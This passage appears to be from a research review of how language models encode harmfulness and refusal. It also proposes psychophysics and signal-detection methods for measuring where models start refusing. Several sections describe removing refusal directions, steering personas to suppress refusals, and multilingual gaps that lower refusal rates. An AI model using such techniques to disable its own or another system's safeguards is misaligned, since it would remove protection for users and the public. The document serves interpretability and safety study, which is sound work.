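Shah and colleagues next removed each probe's direction and trained a second probe on what was left. The second probes were also highly accurate, and they take this as a sign that each type of harm may be represented nonlinearly. A simpler explanation is that the information is spread over more than one linear direction. It is also easy to find a second direction that separates the two groups when there are thousands of dimensions and so few prompts. At most, these results are evidence for several linear directions,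 and they don't show whether the representation is nonlinear.

The more informative result is that the model's behaviour barely changed. On 100 harmful prompts, 89% of the original model's responses were safe, compared with 91% after the researchers removed all 55 directions at five layers. Removing a refusal direction normally reduces refusals sharply, so refusal doesn't seem to depend on these harmfulness directions. However, the intervention changed only the output of the attention blocks, and the model may have recovered the information elsewhere.

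### Clusters in a plot

Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*, make the most direct claim that refusal is nonlinear. They recorded activations for harmful instructions and for Alpaca instructions in six models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen2 and Bloom families, each with at most about three billion parameters. They then reduced the activations to a few dimensions using principal component analysis (PCA), t-SNE and UMAP. PCA is linear and keeps only the few directions along which the activations vary most. t-SNE and UMAP are nonlinear and are designed to keep neighboring points close together in the plot.

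Hildebrandt and colleagues measured separation with the generalized discrimination value (GDV), which is 0 when two groups overlap completely and about −1 when they form tight, distant clusters. Depending on the model, the best PCA scores were between −0.40 and −0.51, while t-SNE reached −0.60 to −0.73 and UMAP −0.65 to −0.89. They concluded from this difference that refusal does not lie along a single line.

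The conclusion doesn't follow, because t-SNE and UMAP tighten clusters even when the original data are perfectly linear. Suppose that an activation is just one number, with two harmful requests at 1 and 3 and two harmless ones at −1 and −3. Any cut near zero separates them. For two groups in one dimension, the GDV is

GDV = (average distance within groups − average distance between groups) / 2σ

where σ is the standard deviation of all the points. The average distance is 2 within groups and 4 between them, and σ is 2.24, so the GDV is −0.45. Now squeeze each group towards its own centre, to 1.9 and 2.1 and to −1.9 and −2.1. The distance within groups falls to 0.2, σ falls to 2.00, and the GDV becomes −0.95. The score has more than doubled in size, although a single straight axis separates the groups exactly as well as before.

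PCA can also miss a direction that matters for refusal, because it ranks directions by how much activations vary along them, regardless of which requests are harmful. Reblitz-Richardson found a refusal direction in OLMo-3 along which activations vary so little that a PCA plot could leave it out, even if that direction controlled refusal perfectly.

The study also compared only harmful and harmless prompts, not refused and answered ones. In Qwen2-0.5B, PCA separated the groups best in the first layer, where the model has hardly begun to combine words, so at least some of the separation probably comes from wording and format. Clear separation also does not imply influence on refusal. When Rumbelow replaced the harmful part of each activation with its benign counterpart at layer 14, Gemma answered 88% of harmful prompts and Llama 91%. When the same replacement was made at the layers that separated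 the two groups most clearly, Gemma answered only 22% and Llama 16%.

### Do nonlinear probes find more?

A fairer test of curvature is to train a linear and a nonlinear probe on the original activations and compare them. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) includes such a comparison, in experiments on two models that readily answer harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 and a copy of Llama 3 8B with its refusal direction removed. The linear probe draws one flat boundary through the activations. The nonlinear probe transforms each activation with a function like the max(0, …) above, then combines 16 boundaries, so its overall boundary can curve.

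Before further training, the linear and nonlinear detectors identified harmful responses about equally well. The researchers then trained each model to avoid activations that a detector flagged, refitting the detector as the model changed. Both detectors gave similar trade-offs between safety and general ability, though the nonlinear one did slightly better. On Mistral, varying the number of boundaries from 1 to 64 made little difference.

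Fresh linear probes still detected harmful text after Mistral and Llama had been trained against the nonlinear detector. The probes' AUROC was 0.85 for Mistral and 0.87 for Llama, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before that training. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful example scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If harmfulness followed a sharp curve, the nonlinear detector should have clearly outperformed linear probes from the start. The results are good evidence against strong curvature in these two models, but they concern the text the models write, not the requests they receive.

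One weakness of the linear probe was its sensitivity to alarming words. When one of the trained Llama models responded to a harmful request with a dessert recipe, the probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb", though the average score for the recipe was still benign. A probe can evidently respond to both context and isolated words, and easy test data won't show how much it relies on each.

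### Hard negatives and other languages

The harmless examples that a probe has to reject are called negatives. Recipes and travel questions are easy negatives, because they hardly resemble requests for weapons. "How do I kill a Python process?" is a hard one. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained linear probes on English activations with each kind, using Alpaca for the easy negatives and the safe prompts in XSTest for the hard ones. They then applied the probes to machine translations of the same prompts into nine languages. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave these AUROC values, among others:

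| Language | Easy negatives | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

The English row matters most for the question of linearity. A linear probe separated "kill a process" from "kill a person", and many pairs like them, almost perfectly. It did so best at layer 23 of 28, whereas layer 13 was best for easy negatives. That is what one would expect if the model needs extra layers to combine the words and then writes the result as a linear feature. (The paper describes the XSTest contrast prompts as safe, but they are the unsafe half of the set, so this is presumably a slip.)

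But a direction learned from harmless prompts that are easy to distinguish from harmful ones may not be the right one. Balani and Panda cite an experiment by Schwarz in which a difference-in-means probe had an AUROC above 0.99 when harmful and harmless prompts came from different sources, but only 0.59 to 0.69 on pairs matched for topic and wording. The English result above suggests that matched prompts can be linearly separable. Most likely, the useful direction exists but difference-in-means on easy data misses it. Refusal directions may have the same problem, since researchers usually estimate them from equally easy contrasts.

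The collapse in Amharic, Swahili and Telugu could come from poor translation. Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and measured how closely they matched the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored about the same, but the fall in AUROC from easy to hard negatives was 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. General translation quality is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the translations could still have lost the English double meanings that many XSTest prompts depend on. A literal translation of "kill a process" may sound violent or make no sense, yet still translate back into the right English words. The number of tokens the model needs per word also accounted for part of the difference between languages.

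Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) take the opposite view in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. Across three models and 23 languages, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 87.9% in languages with abundant training text to 43.9% in languages with little. A direction learned from the first group still separated harmful from harmless requests in the second, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most cases, but the harmful requests scored lower along it than in the first group. Adding more of the direction restored many refusals, and as few as one or two examples per class often improved a classifier's threshold for a new language.

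The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Aziz and colleagues used clearly harmless prompts as negatives, so they could show that a usable signal remains, but not that it captures harm well enough for difficult cases. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* also found that harmful and harmless prompts form the clearest clusters in English. A low-resource language probably weakens the harm signal on obvious requests and makes the model much worse at distinguishing harmful from harmless requests in borderline cases. The weaker signal moves the threshold, so a request has to be worse before the model refuses it. Poorer discrimination means the model ranks requests less accurately by harm, which would make refusal look more gradual along any series of increasingly harmful requests.

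### How much of its own judgement does a model use?

A model can judge an action wrong and still agree to help with it. Reblitz-Richardson studied how moral judgement and refusal are connected in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, starting from a set of directions that distinguish texts about moral situations from neutral ones. The experiment used 42 pairs of closely matched requests on which the model's moral judgements differed. For each pair, Reblitz-Richardson copied part of the activation from one request into the other and measured how far this shifted the model's moral judgement and its tendency to refuse. The table shows each shift as a share of the shift from copying the whole activation.

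| Number of moral directions copied | Shift in judgement | Shift in refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

Copying more than three directions kept changing the judgement but had no further effect on refusal. Copying a single harm direction produced 33% of the refusal shift, at least as much as copying all sixteen moral directions. So refusal in OLMo-3 seems to depend partly on a fairly crude harm signal and largely on other factors that the experiment doesn't identify. The sample is small, and the confidence interval for the paper's overall comparison between judgement and refusal includes zero.

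In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, the moral directions produced 85% of the refusal shift and 79% of the judgement shift, so refusal in that model depends on much the same information as judgement. Qwen2.5-7B's results fell in between, but there were too few pairs to draw a conclusion.

OLMo-3 also received requests at four levels of increasing severity. It refused 0%, 17%, 0% and 17% of the harmful ones, and none of the benign ones. Reblitz-Richardson interprets this as a weak link between severity and refusal, which fits the idea of a crude harm signal. These rates are little evidence about the shape of the boundary, because one refusal among six requests would give 17%, and a model that hardly ever refuses may not have reached its threshold at all. Llama-3.1 refused nine out of ten harmful requests in the same paper, so it would be a better model to test at different levels of severity.

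### When the persona changes the response to harm

The persona a model adopts is the best candidate for gating. Chat models have directions for character traits as well as for refusal, and steering along one of the trait directions makes a model more compliant. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this steering reduced refusals of harmful requests from 97% to 2%.

A large drop alone doesn't establish gating. Let s be the harm signal, c a constant and z the logit for refusing, as in the toy model. A persona could act in either of two ways:

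- It could subtract a fixed amount d, so that z = s + c − d.
- It could multiply the harm signal by a factor g between 0 and 1, so that z = g·s + c.

If 97% and 2% described a single request, its z would fall from 3.5 to −3.9, so d would be about 7.4. A request that the model normally refuses 99.99% of the time has a z of 9.2. Subtracting 7.4 would leave 1.8, and the model would still refuse the request 86% of the time. With a fully closed gate (g = 0), the harm signal would have no effect, so the model would refuse the most harmful request no more often than any other. A single average for harmful requests doesn't distinguish the two accounts, but measuring refusal at several levels of harm would.

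Evidence from different layers suggests that the persona acts something like a gate. The model apparently still computes a tendency to refuse, and the persona blocks it in later layers. Adding the refusal direction back at late layers partly restored refusals, but adding it at early layers didn't. If the persona only subtracted a fixed amount, an early addition should also have helped, because the residual stream would have carried it forward. Removing the persona direction from a group of late layers brought refusals back to their normal level, while removing a random direction didn't.

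Refusal also depends on what a model infers about the user. *User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models* divides these inferences into knowledge, intent, emotion and belief. It finds that each occupies a small subspace of several dimensions, and that these subspaces affect refusal.

In reasoning models, the text a model writes before its answer can have a similar influence. Reblitz-Richardson started GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning with an analysis that made a benign request look incriminating, and the model refused in all seven cases. When the analysis instead excused a harmful request, the model complied in six of ten cases. The samples are tiny, but they show that a request's wording alone doesn't determine where it falls relative to the boundary.

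### Does any of this contradict a single refusal direction?

Arditi and colleagues claimed that moving activations along one direction is enough to turn refusal on or off. Most of the evidence for complexity concerns harmfulness rather than refusal. A model could have dozens of harm concepts, or confuse them in Amharic, and its final decision to refuse could still depend on a single direction. In OLMo-3, removing the refusal direction cut refusals from 25% to zero and left the accuracy of the model's moral judgements almost unchanged, as we would expect if refusal had a separate, narrow mechanism. In Llama-3.1, removing the refusal direction reduced the accuracy of moral judgements from 75% to 60%, so refusal and moral judgement are partly entangled in that model.

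Other findings add dimensions to refusal without challenging the claim. Joad and colleagues explain their many directions as a shared core plus features that shape the style of each type of refusal. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) supports this with an experiment on Gemma-2-9B. Adding a direction for harmful content when the model was asked about itself made its refusals sound more like refusals of harmful requests, but it still refused over 80% of the time. A blog post, *Refusal Is Complicated As Hell*, reports perpendicular directions for two categories of harm, but cautions that the two have not yet been proven to have different causes.

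Persona gating comes closest to contradicting the claim that adding the refusal direction is sufficient to produce refusal. If adding it at an early layer fails to produce refusals under a compliant persona, the claim holds only for particular layers and a normal persona. The evidence that harmfulness is encoded on a curved surface is much weaker. It rests mainly on plots that would look the same if the encoding were linear, and the direct comparison of probes found little that a curve would explain. However, that comparison didn't concentrate on borderline requests, where a curve would matter most for the boundary.

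Because models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, a sharp boundary could arise in either signal. As requests become gradually more harmful, the harm signal at the instruction token might rise evenly while the refusal signal at the template token jumps, or the harm signal might jump first and the refusal signal follow it. The refusal rate alone can't distinguish these cases, so an experiment would have to record both signals for each request, with the persona and language held constant.

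## How can psychophysics measure the boundary of refusal?

Psychophysics is the branch of psychology that measures how responses depend on stimuli. In a hearing test, for example, a listener reports whether they heard each of a series of faint tones. A single report is weak evidence, but the share of tones heard at each loudness forms a curve. Psychologists use this curve to estimate the listener's threshold and how sharp it is.

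Liang and Acuna (2019), in *Artificial mental phenomena*, proposed using psychophysical methods on AI models. Working with word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector, they blended a male and a female word in different proportions and checked which gender the system assigned to an occupation such as electrician. If the assigned gender switched anywhere other than at an even blend, they counted that as a bias. To study refusal, a researcher would replace the blend with a continuum of requests from benign to harmful. A good continuum is hard to build, but once one exists, the researcher can fit a curve to the refusal rates along it.

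### The psychometric function

A common choice of curve has four parameters:

P(x) = g + (1 − g − l) / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here x is a request's position on the continuum and P(x) is the probability of refusal. The threshold m sets where the curve rises, and the slope k sets how steeply. The floor g is the refusal rate for clearly benign requests, and the lapse rate l is the rate at which the model answers clearly harmful ones.

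The boundary width follows from k, much as it followed from the temperature in the toy model with two opening words. When g and l are zero, refusal reaches 10% at x = m − ln 9/k and 90% at x = m + ln 9/k, so

width = 2 ln 9 / k ≈ 4.39 / k

Liang and Acuna measure sharpness by the just-noticeable difference, which they define as the interval over which the curve rises by 50 percentage points, centered on its midpoint. For this curve, it equals (2 ln 3)/k, half the boundary width.

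When g and l are not zero, the refusal rate at m is (1 + g − l)/2 instead of one half, and it never rises above 1 − l. A model that answers 20% of even the most harmful requests therefore has no 90% point. Its curve may still rise abruptly from 0 to 80%, so it makes sense to report 4.39/k as the width of the rise and to give l separately.

Leaving l out of the fit can make a sharp boundary look gradual. With m = 0.5 and k = 20, a curve without lapses gives a request at 0.9 about a 1 in 3,000 chance of an answer. If the model answers that request even once in 20 tries, the whole curve has to flatten to fit that result.

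### How many answers does it take?

With m = 0.5, k = 20 and no floor or lapses, the boundary is 0.22 wide. Suppose a researcher collects 20 answers at each of three positions. The last column shows the range that would contain the number of refusals in at least 95% of such experiments.

| Position | Chance of refusal | Refusals in 20 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 12% | 0 to 5 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 6 to 14 |
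| 0.6 | 88% | 15 to 20 |

The standard error of a refusal rate p from n answers is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 11 percentage points at the threshold. Even so, these 60 answers locate the threshold well, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.47 to 0.53, but they measure the boundary's sharpness much less precisely. The interval for k runs from about 10 to 30, so the width could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.42. With 200 answers at each position, the range for the width narrows to between 0.19 and 0.26. An experiment can therefore be large enough to show that two models have different thresholds but far too small to show which has the sharper boundary.

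Positions where the model refuses about 50% of the time are the most useful for estimating m, and those where it refuses about 8% or 92% of the time are the most useful for the slope.

If a model never refuses at position 0.4 and always refuses at 0.5, no finite slope fits best, because a steeper curve always fits slightly better. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports this problem in recent models, though their task was to reject flawed cases, not refuse requests. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 70 flawed cases, so the data show only that its threshold is below a flaw of 0.01%. GPT-6 Astra missed one of 34 flaws in one group of cases, and its slope estimate was unbounded. The study sensibly reports a bracket for each threshold. In the refusal example, the bracket would be 0.4 to 0.5, and with 20 answers at each position, the transition's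 width would probably be no more than about 0.12. Narrowing that estimate would require testing requests between the two positions.

### Constant stimuli, limits and staircases

In the method of constant stimuli, the researcher fixes the positions in advance and presents each one many times in random order. *Non-invasive peripheral nerve stimulation selectively enhances speech category learning in adults* used seven pitch steps between two Mandarin tones, and listeners labelled each step 20 times, once in each of 20 shuffled blocks. The method is slow with people, but it is the natural default for measuring refusal because language models answer quickly and a fresh conversation carries no memory of earlier requests.

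The method of limits goes through the continuum in order. An ascending series starts at the benign end and stops at the first refusal, while a descending series starts at the harmful end and stops at the first answer. People's thresholds can differ between the two series because they get used to giving the same response or start to anticipate a change.

Ascending and descending series also give different thresholds because of the stopping rule. In an ascending series, the model gets several chances to refuse before it reaches the threshold, and one refusal ends the series. With the example curve and steps of 0.1, taking the midpoint between the last answer and the first refusal gives an average threshold of 0.48. Descending series give 0.52. Smaller steps widen this gap because they add chances to stop early. A difference between ascending and descending series therefore shows that the model's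 response depends on what came before only if it exceeds the gap that the stopping rule produces when each prompt is sent in a fresh conversation.

In a staircase procedure, each request is one step milder than the last if the model refused and one step more harmful if it answered. A run that starts at 0.8 with steps of 0.1 might get refusals at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, an answer at 0.5, refusals at 0.6 and 0.5, and an answer at 0.4. The run soon hovers around the threshold m, and the average of the levels where it changes direction estimates m with few requests. Statisticians described this procedure in 1948 for testing how easily explosives go off, where every trial is expensive.

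A simple staircase provides little information about the boundary width because most of its trials fall near a 50% refusal rate. Two modified staircases can help. One moves down only after two refusals in a row and up after any answer, so it settles where the chance of two refusals in a row is one half, which is a refusal rate of 71%. The other moves up only after two answers in a row and down after any refusal, so it settles at 29%. On a curve without floor or lapses, these two points are 1.76/k apart, and multiplying that distance by 2.5 gives the boundary width.

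More elaborate methods refit the curve after every answer and choose the most informative next request. *ALINE* (2025) compares several of these methods on a four-parameter curve. QUEST+, an established method, estimated the floor and lapse rate poorly because it concentrated on the threshold and slope, which are easier to learn. This is a serious weakness for a safety test, because the lapse rate is the share of plainly harmful requests that a model answers, and it could matter more than the exact position of the threshold.

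### Sensitivity and criterion

Most safety test sets have no continuum, only requests labelled harmful or benign. Signal detection theory extracts two numbers from such data. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and FA (for "false alarm") the share of benign requests that it refuses. Sensitivity d′ and criterion c are

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −(z(H) + z(FA)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal distribution, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A higher d′ means that refusal separates harmful from benign requests better, and a lower c means that the model is more likely to refuse any request, harmful or benign.

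| | H | FA | z(H) | z(FA) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 69% | 6% | 0.50 | −1.55 | 2.05 | 0.53 |
| Model B | 95% | 33% | 1.64 | −0.44 | 2.08 | −0.60 |

Model B would look much safer if tested only on harmful requests, but much worse if tested only on benign ones. On an equal mix of the two, both models decide correctly about 81% of the time. They distinguish harmful from benign requests almost equally well and differ mainly in how readily they refuse.

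Real models show the same pattern. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares two models deciding whether a question requires a software tool. Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini were about equally accurate (65% and 64%), but Gemma rarely called the tool (c = 0.76) and Phi called it on most questions (c = −0.64). *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) applies the formulas to refusal in 13 models and finds that system prompts mainly shift the criterion.

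If a model refuses every harmful request, z(H) is infinite. Both studies avoid this with the usual correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests. A perfect score on 20 harmful and 20 benign requests then gives a d′ of 3.96, and a perfect score on 100 of each gives 5.16. The difference comes entirely from the number of requests, so comparing high values of d′ across test sets of different sizes is risky.

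The formulas also assume that the model's evidence of harm varies as much among harmful requests as among benign ones. Suppose this evidence has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for benign requests, and a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 for harmful ones. If the model refuses everything above 0, d′ is 1.5. If it refuses everything above 2, d′ is 2.5, even though only the cut-off has changed. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) studied a related task, how well a model's confidence separates its correct answers to factual questions from its incorrect ones, and found unequal spread in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature.

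Finally, a high d′ does not by itself mean a sharp boundary. Replace the logistic curve with a very similar one, the cumulative normal curve with spread σ, and suppose that all benign requests lie at x₀ and all harmful ones at x₁. Then

d′ = (x₁ − x₀) / σ

c = (m − midpoint of x₀ and x₁) / σ

A model can score a high d′ because its boundary is narrow (small σ) or because the test set contains only clear cases (large x₁ − x₀). The criterion c also depends on σ, so it can differ between two models with the same threshold.

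### Temperature changes the slope

In the toy model, lowering the temperature narrowed the boundary, and greedy decoding turned it into a step. The same effect distorts fitted slopes. If the logit difference z rises evenly along the continuum, so that z = k₀(x − m), the slope measured at temperature τ is

k = k₀ / τ

A slope of 20 measured at temperature 0.5 and a slope of 10 measured at temperature 1 could come from the same model. Multiplying the slope k by the temperature τ puts the two slopes on the same scale, at least when there are only two options.

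Temperature can also change both signal detection measures. At temperature 1, the toy model refuses a benign request (z = −1) 27% of the time and a harmful one (z = 2) 88% of the time, so d′ is 1.80 and c is −0.28. At temperature 0.5, it refuses them 12% and 98% of the time, so d′ is 3.28 and c is −0.46.

Cacioli tested whether temperature shifts only the criterion, as changes in payment do in experiments with people. Three small open models each answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2, or 168,000 trials in total. The evidence on each trial was the average log-probability of the words in the model's answer. Raising the temperature shifted the criterion, but it also made this evidence better at separating correct from incorrect answers, with the AUROC rising by 0.07 to 0.15. The models had not become more knowledgeable, and the accuracy of Llama 3 8B's base version,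 for instance, fell from 59% to 34% on one set of questions. Temperature changes which answers a model produces, so each setting amounts to a test on different material. These trials didn't involve refusal, and they measure a different kind of sensitivity from the toy example, but the trials and the example are both good reasons to hold temperature constant when comparing boundaries.

It is better still to record the logit difference as well as the sampled answers. For a real model, with many possible opening words, a researcher can add up the probabilities of all the openings that signal a refusal. If the total at temperature 1 is R, then

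z = ln(R / (1 − R))

This takes one run per request and has no sampling error. Plotting z along the continuum shows whether an abrupt switch comes from the model or only from the decoding. The main weakness is that the opening doesn't always determine the rest of the reply, as Llama 2's answer about killing time at the airport showed. The logits are therefore worth checking against complete replies.

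Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, recorded both measures for visual judgements. In one task, Qwen 2.5 7B judged which of two patches had the higher contrast. Its choices followed an S-shaped curve as the contrast difference grew, while the average logit difference rose roughly in a straight line. Among images with the same contrast difference, the model was more often right when the logit difference was larger. The logits therefore contained information about individual images beyond the contrast difference and the model's choice.

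### Many steps can add up to a smooth curve

Human psychometric curves usually rise gradually. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (Zhang, 2025) gives noisy internal representations and the gradual accumulation of evidence as the standard explanations. Zhang instead proposes that telling similar stimuli apart takes effort, so it is worth responding only approximately. None of these explanations applies directly to a language model, which in principle computes the same logits for the same prompt every time. The curves that Kumaran and colleagues measured were smooth because each contrast level included many images with different incidental details.

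Averaging over prompts can make abrupt boundaries look gradual. Suppose a researcher builds ten series of requests on ten topics, and in each series the model switches abruptly from always answering to always refusing. The thresholds are 0.35, 0.41, 0.44, 0.47, 0.49, 0.51, 0.53, 0.56, 0.59 and 0.65. The average refusal rate is then 10% at position 0.4, 50% at 0.5 and 90% at 0.6, which is almost exactly the gradual curve with k = 20. Abrupt thresholds with a standard deviation of 0.09 can produce such a curve.

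Researchers can distinguish the two accounts by repeating each prompt. If they collect 20 answers for each of the ten topics at position 0.5, both accounts predict about 100 refusals out of 200. With abrupt switches, five topics produce 20 refusals each and the other five produce none, whereas with a gradual boundary every topic produces about ten. The simplest way to avoid confusing the two is to fit a separate curve to each series. If there are too few answers for that, a mixed-effects model can estimate one slope for all the series while allowing each its own threshold.

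Speech researchers face a similar ambiguity. Kim, McMurray and colleagues (2025), in *The consistency of categorization-consistency in speech perception*, consider a listener who hears a sound as 30% "p" and 70% "b". The curve is steep if the listener always picks the likelier label, and shallow if the listener says "p" 30% of the time. A listener who hears only clean categories can also produce a shallow curve if noise sometimes puts a sound in the wrong category. Always picking the likelier label corresponds closely to greedy decoding, and answering "p" 30% of the time corresponds closely to sampling at temperature 1.

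Kim and colleagues replaced the forced choice with a line on which 68 listeners marked how close each sound was to either end. If perception is graded, the marks for ambiguous sounds should cluster around the middle, whereas if it is categorical but noisy, they should be scattered between the two ends. Logit differences can be used in the same way to study refusal. For requests near the threshold, values clustered around zero would suggest a graded boundary, while values split between strongly positive and strongly negative would suggest abrupt switches at different places.

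### Slopes and crossing points for decisions to act

Dong and colleagues provide the fullest example of these methods applied to language models, and their results show how misleading a fitted slope can be. They asked 44 open models whether using a certain tool was a wise choice in a physical situation, such as running a humidifier in a very dry room. Each situation has a state v, with 0 as the goal, and each tool changes the state by an amount t. The evidence for acting is

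U = |v| − |v + t|

which measures how much closer to the goal the tool brings the situation. A humidifier that adds two units of moisture scores +2 in a room at −2, and −2 in a room at +3. They then fitted a two-parameter logistic curve to each model's share of "Yes" answers. The last column below is 4.39 divided by the slope.

| Model | Slope | Crossing point | Implied 10–90% width |
|---|---|---|---|
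| GLM-4-32B | 0.67 | +1.89 | 6.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.65 | +1.29 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.58 | +0.14 | 7.6 |
| phi-4 | 0.51 | +1.67 | 8.6 |
| InternLM2.5-7B | 0.25 | −1.03 | 17.6 |

A positive crossing point means a model outputs Yes less often than the evidence warrants. Of the 21 models whose crossing points were well determined, 18 had positive ones. Slopes generally rose with size within a family, for example from 0.34 for the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to 0.58 for the 32-billion-parameter version. Size didn't determine the crossing point, since two 24-billion-parameter releases of Mistral Small had crossing points of +2.18 and −1.10.

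In the raw data, the share of Yes answers jumped significantly between −1 and 0 in 19 of the 21 models and was flat on both sides. No model said Yes reliably more often at +3 than at +1. The implied widths are very large for a scale that runs only from −3 to +3 because the low upper plateau reduces the fitted slopes. The median model accepted only about half of the helpful actions. A curve with a lapse rate would describe this as a narrow boundary with lapses of about 50%. In nine models the share never reached one half, so their crossing points are extrapolations. Dong and colleagues are aware of this and rely only on the sign and rank of the crossing points.

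The plateau mostly reflects pooling across tools, not random variation in each model's answers. Each model answered each question once, at temperature 0.7. When nine models answered again with a different random seed, they gave the same answer to 93% to 100% of the questions. A Yes rate of 50% therefore mostly means that a model consistently accepts some tools and consistently rejects others.

A model's preference for answering "Yes" or "No" can also shift the crossing point. Dong and colleagues checked for this by reversing the question so that "No" meant acting, for instance by asking whether using the tool was a mistake. In 4 of 16 models, most of the apparent caution was a preference for answering "No". The other 12 remained cautious after this correction. A refusal study that asks models "Would you refuse this request?" would need the same check, and would still measure models' reports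 about themselves rather than their behavior.

Sensitivity and criterion also respond differently to training. Training four models to imitate steered copies of themselves moved their crossing points towards acting but didn't significantly change their slopes. Training on correct answers raised the slope, from 0.47 to 1.09 in Qwen3-8B, and moved the crossing point close to zero, but the gain in sensitivity didn't extend to other tests. If refusal works similarly, developers can move its boundary fairly easily, but improving a model's ability to tell harmful from benign requests is harder.

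### Identification and discrimination

A steep curve may suggest that a model sorts requests into two categories and ignores differences within them. Psychologists call this pattern categorical perception, and they need two tasks to establish it. The standard example is the delay between the burst of a consonant and the start of voicing, which is near 0 milliseconds for "b" and around 60 for "p", with a boundary at about 20. *Moving away from deficiency models* explains that listeners can easily tell a delay of 10 milliseconds from one of 30, because they hear one as "b" and the other as "p", but have trouble telling 40 from 60, although the difference is the same.

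In the identification task, listeners label each sound, which gives a psychometric curve. In the discrimination task, they hear two sounds and say whether they differ. Suppose that a listener keeps nothing but the labels, with probabilities p₁ and p₂ of calling each sound a "p". The chance that the two labels differ is

p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)

On the curve with k = 20 and m = 0.5, the probability that two sounds get different labels is 79% for sounds at 0.4 and 0.6, but only 2% for sounds at 0.1 and 0.3. In the strict version of categorical perception, how listeners label sounds fully predicts how well they can tell them apart. If listeners distinguish 0.1 from 0.3 much better than their labels predict, they perceive finer differences than the labels capture, however steep their identification curve is.

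Human listeners usually distinguish sounds better across a category boundary than within a category. In *Speech Perception Deficits in Mandarin-Speaking School-Aged Children with Poor Reading Comprehension*, typically developing children distinguished neighbouring sounds 59% of the time across the boundary between "pa" and "ta". Within "pa" they did so 12% of the time, no better than the 15% of identical pairs they called different. Within "ta" the figure was 40%, so the children could hear differences between sounds they labelled the same. In *The myth of categorical perception* (2022), McMurray goes further and describes categorical perception of speech as a product of the tasks experimenters use.

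In a discrimination task, a researcher could show the model two requests and ask which is more harmful, swapping their order in half the trials to cancel any preference for the first or second option. Suppose the model answers requests at 0.1 and 0.3 on the harm continuum, while 0.4 and 0.6 fall on either side of its refusal threshold. If it compares the first pair as accurately as the second, then it represents degrees of harm even among requests it answers. A peak in accuracy at the threshold would be evidence that it represents harm in categories. The comparison is fair only if both pairs differ equally in harm, which is hard to ensure when building a continuum.

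### Boundaries between numbers

With a language model, researchers can also look for categories directly in the activations. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), Cacioli looked for them at 10 and 100, where numbers gain a digit. Six models with 4 to 9 billion parameters read sentences such as "Approximately 9 cases were observed" with different numbers. At each layer, Cacioli measured the distance between the activations for every pair of numbers and compared two predictions:

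- Continuous: distance = |log a − log b|
- With a boundary: distance = |log a − log b| + 1 if the numbers have different digit counts

In all six models, the second prediction fitted better in every middle and later layer chosen for the main analysis. The step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as an average step, while steps around 15, where the number of digits stays the same, were about average. The boundary model's advantage was 4 to 13 times larger at 100 than at 10.

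All the models' activations showed the same stretching at the boundary, but only Gemma and Qwen could sort numbers by digit count when asked. The other models either had no usable preference or never crossed 50%. A category can therefore shape a model's activations without producing a steep identification curve.

The discrimination task, "Which is larger?", was too easy. The four capable chat models were at least 99.9% accurate, so d′ could not show a peak at the boundary. Cacioli had planned for this and used the size of the logit difference instead. In five of the six models, it was larger for pairs on opposite sides of the boundary than for equally distant pairs on the same side. This supports a boundary effect, but it doesn't show that the models would make fewer errors across the boundary in a harder task. A refusal study would probably have the same problem if its requests differed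 too obviously.

The result most relevant to refusal comes from Cacioli's repeat of the analysis with temperatures from −20 to 100°C, where the boundary between cold and hot depends on meaning and the numbers on either side look alike. None of the six models showed an overall advantage for the boundary prediction. The stretching at 10 and 100 therefore seems to come largely from how the numbers are written, not from knowing a category. However, "hot" and "cold" have no agreed boundary, so a category with a clearer edge might still show the effect.

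Harmful and benign are also categories of meaning, but the wording of requests usually changes along with their harmfulness. If activations jump when "weeds" becomes "neighbour", the cause could be the new word rather than the harm. A refusal study would need control series in which the words change just as much while the requests stay benign. It would then need to check whether the activations move further at the refusal threshold than at the same word changes in the controls.

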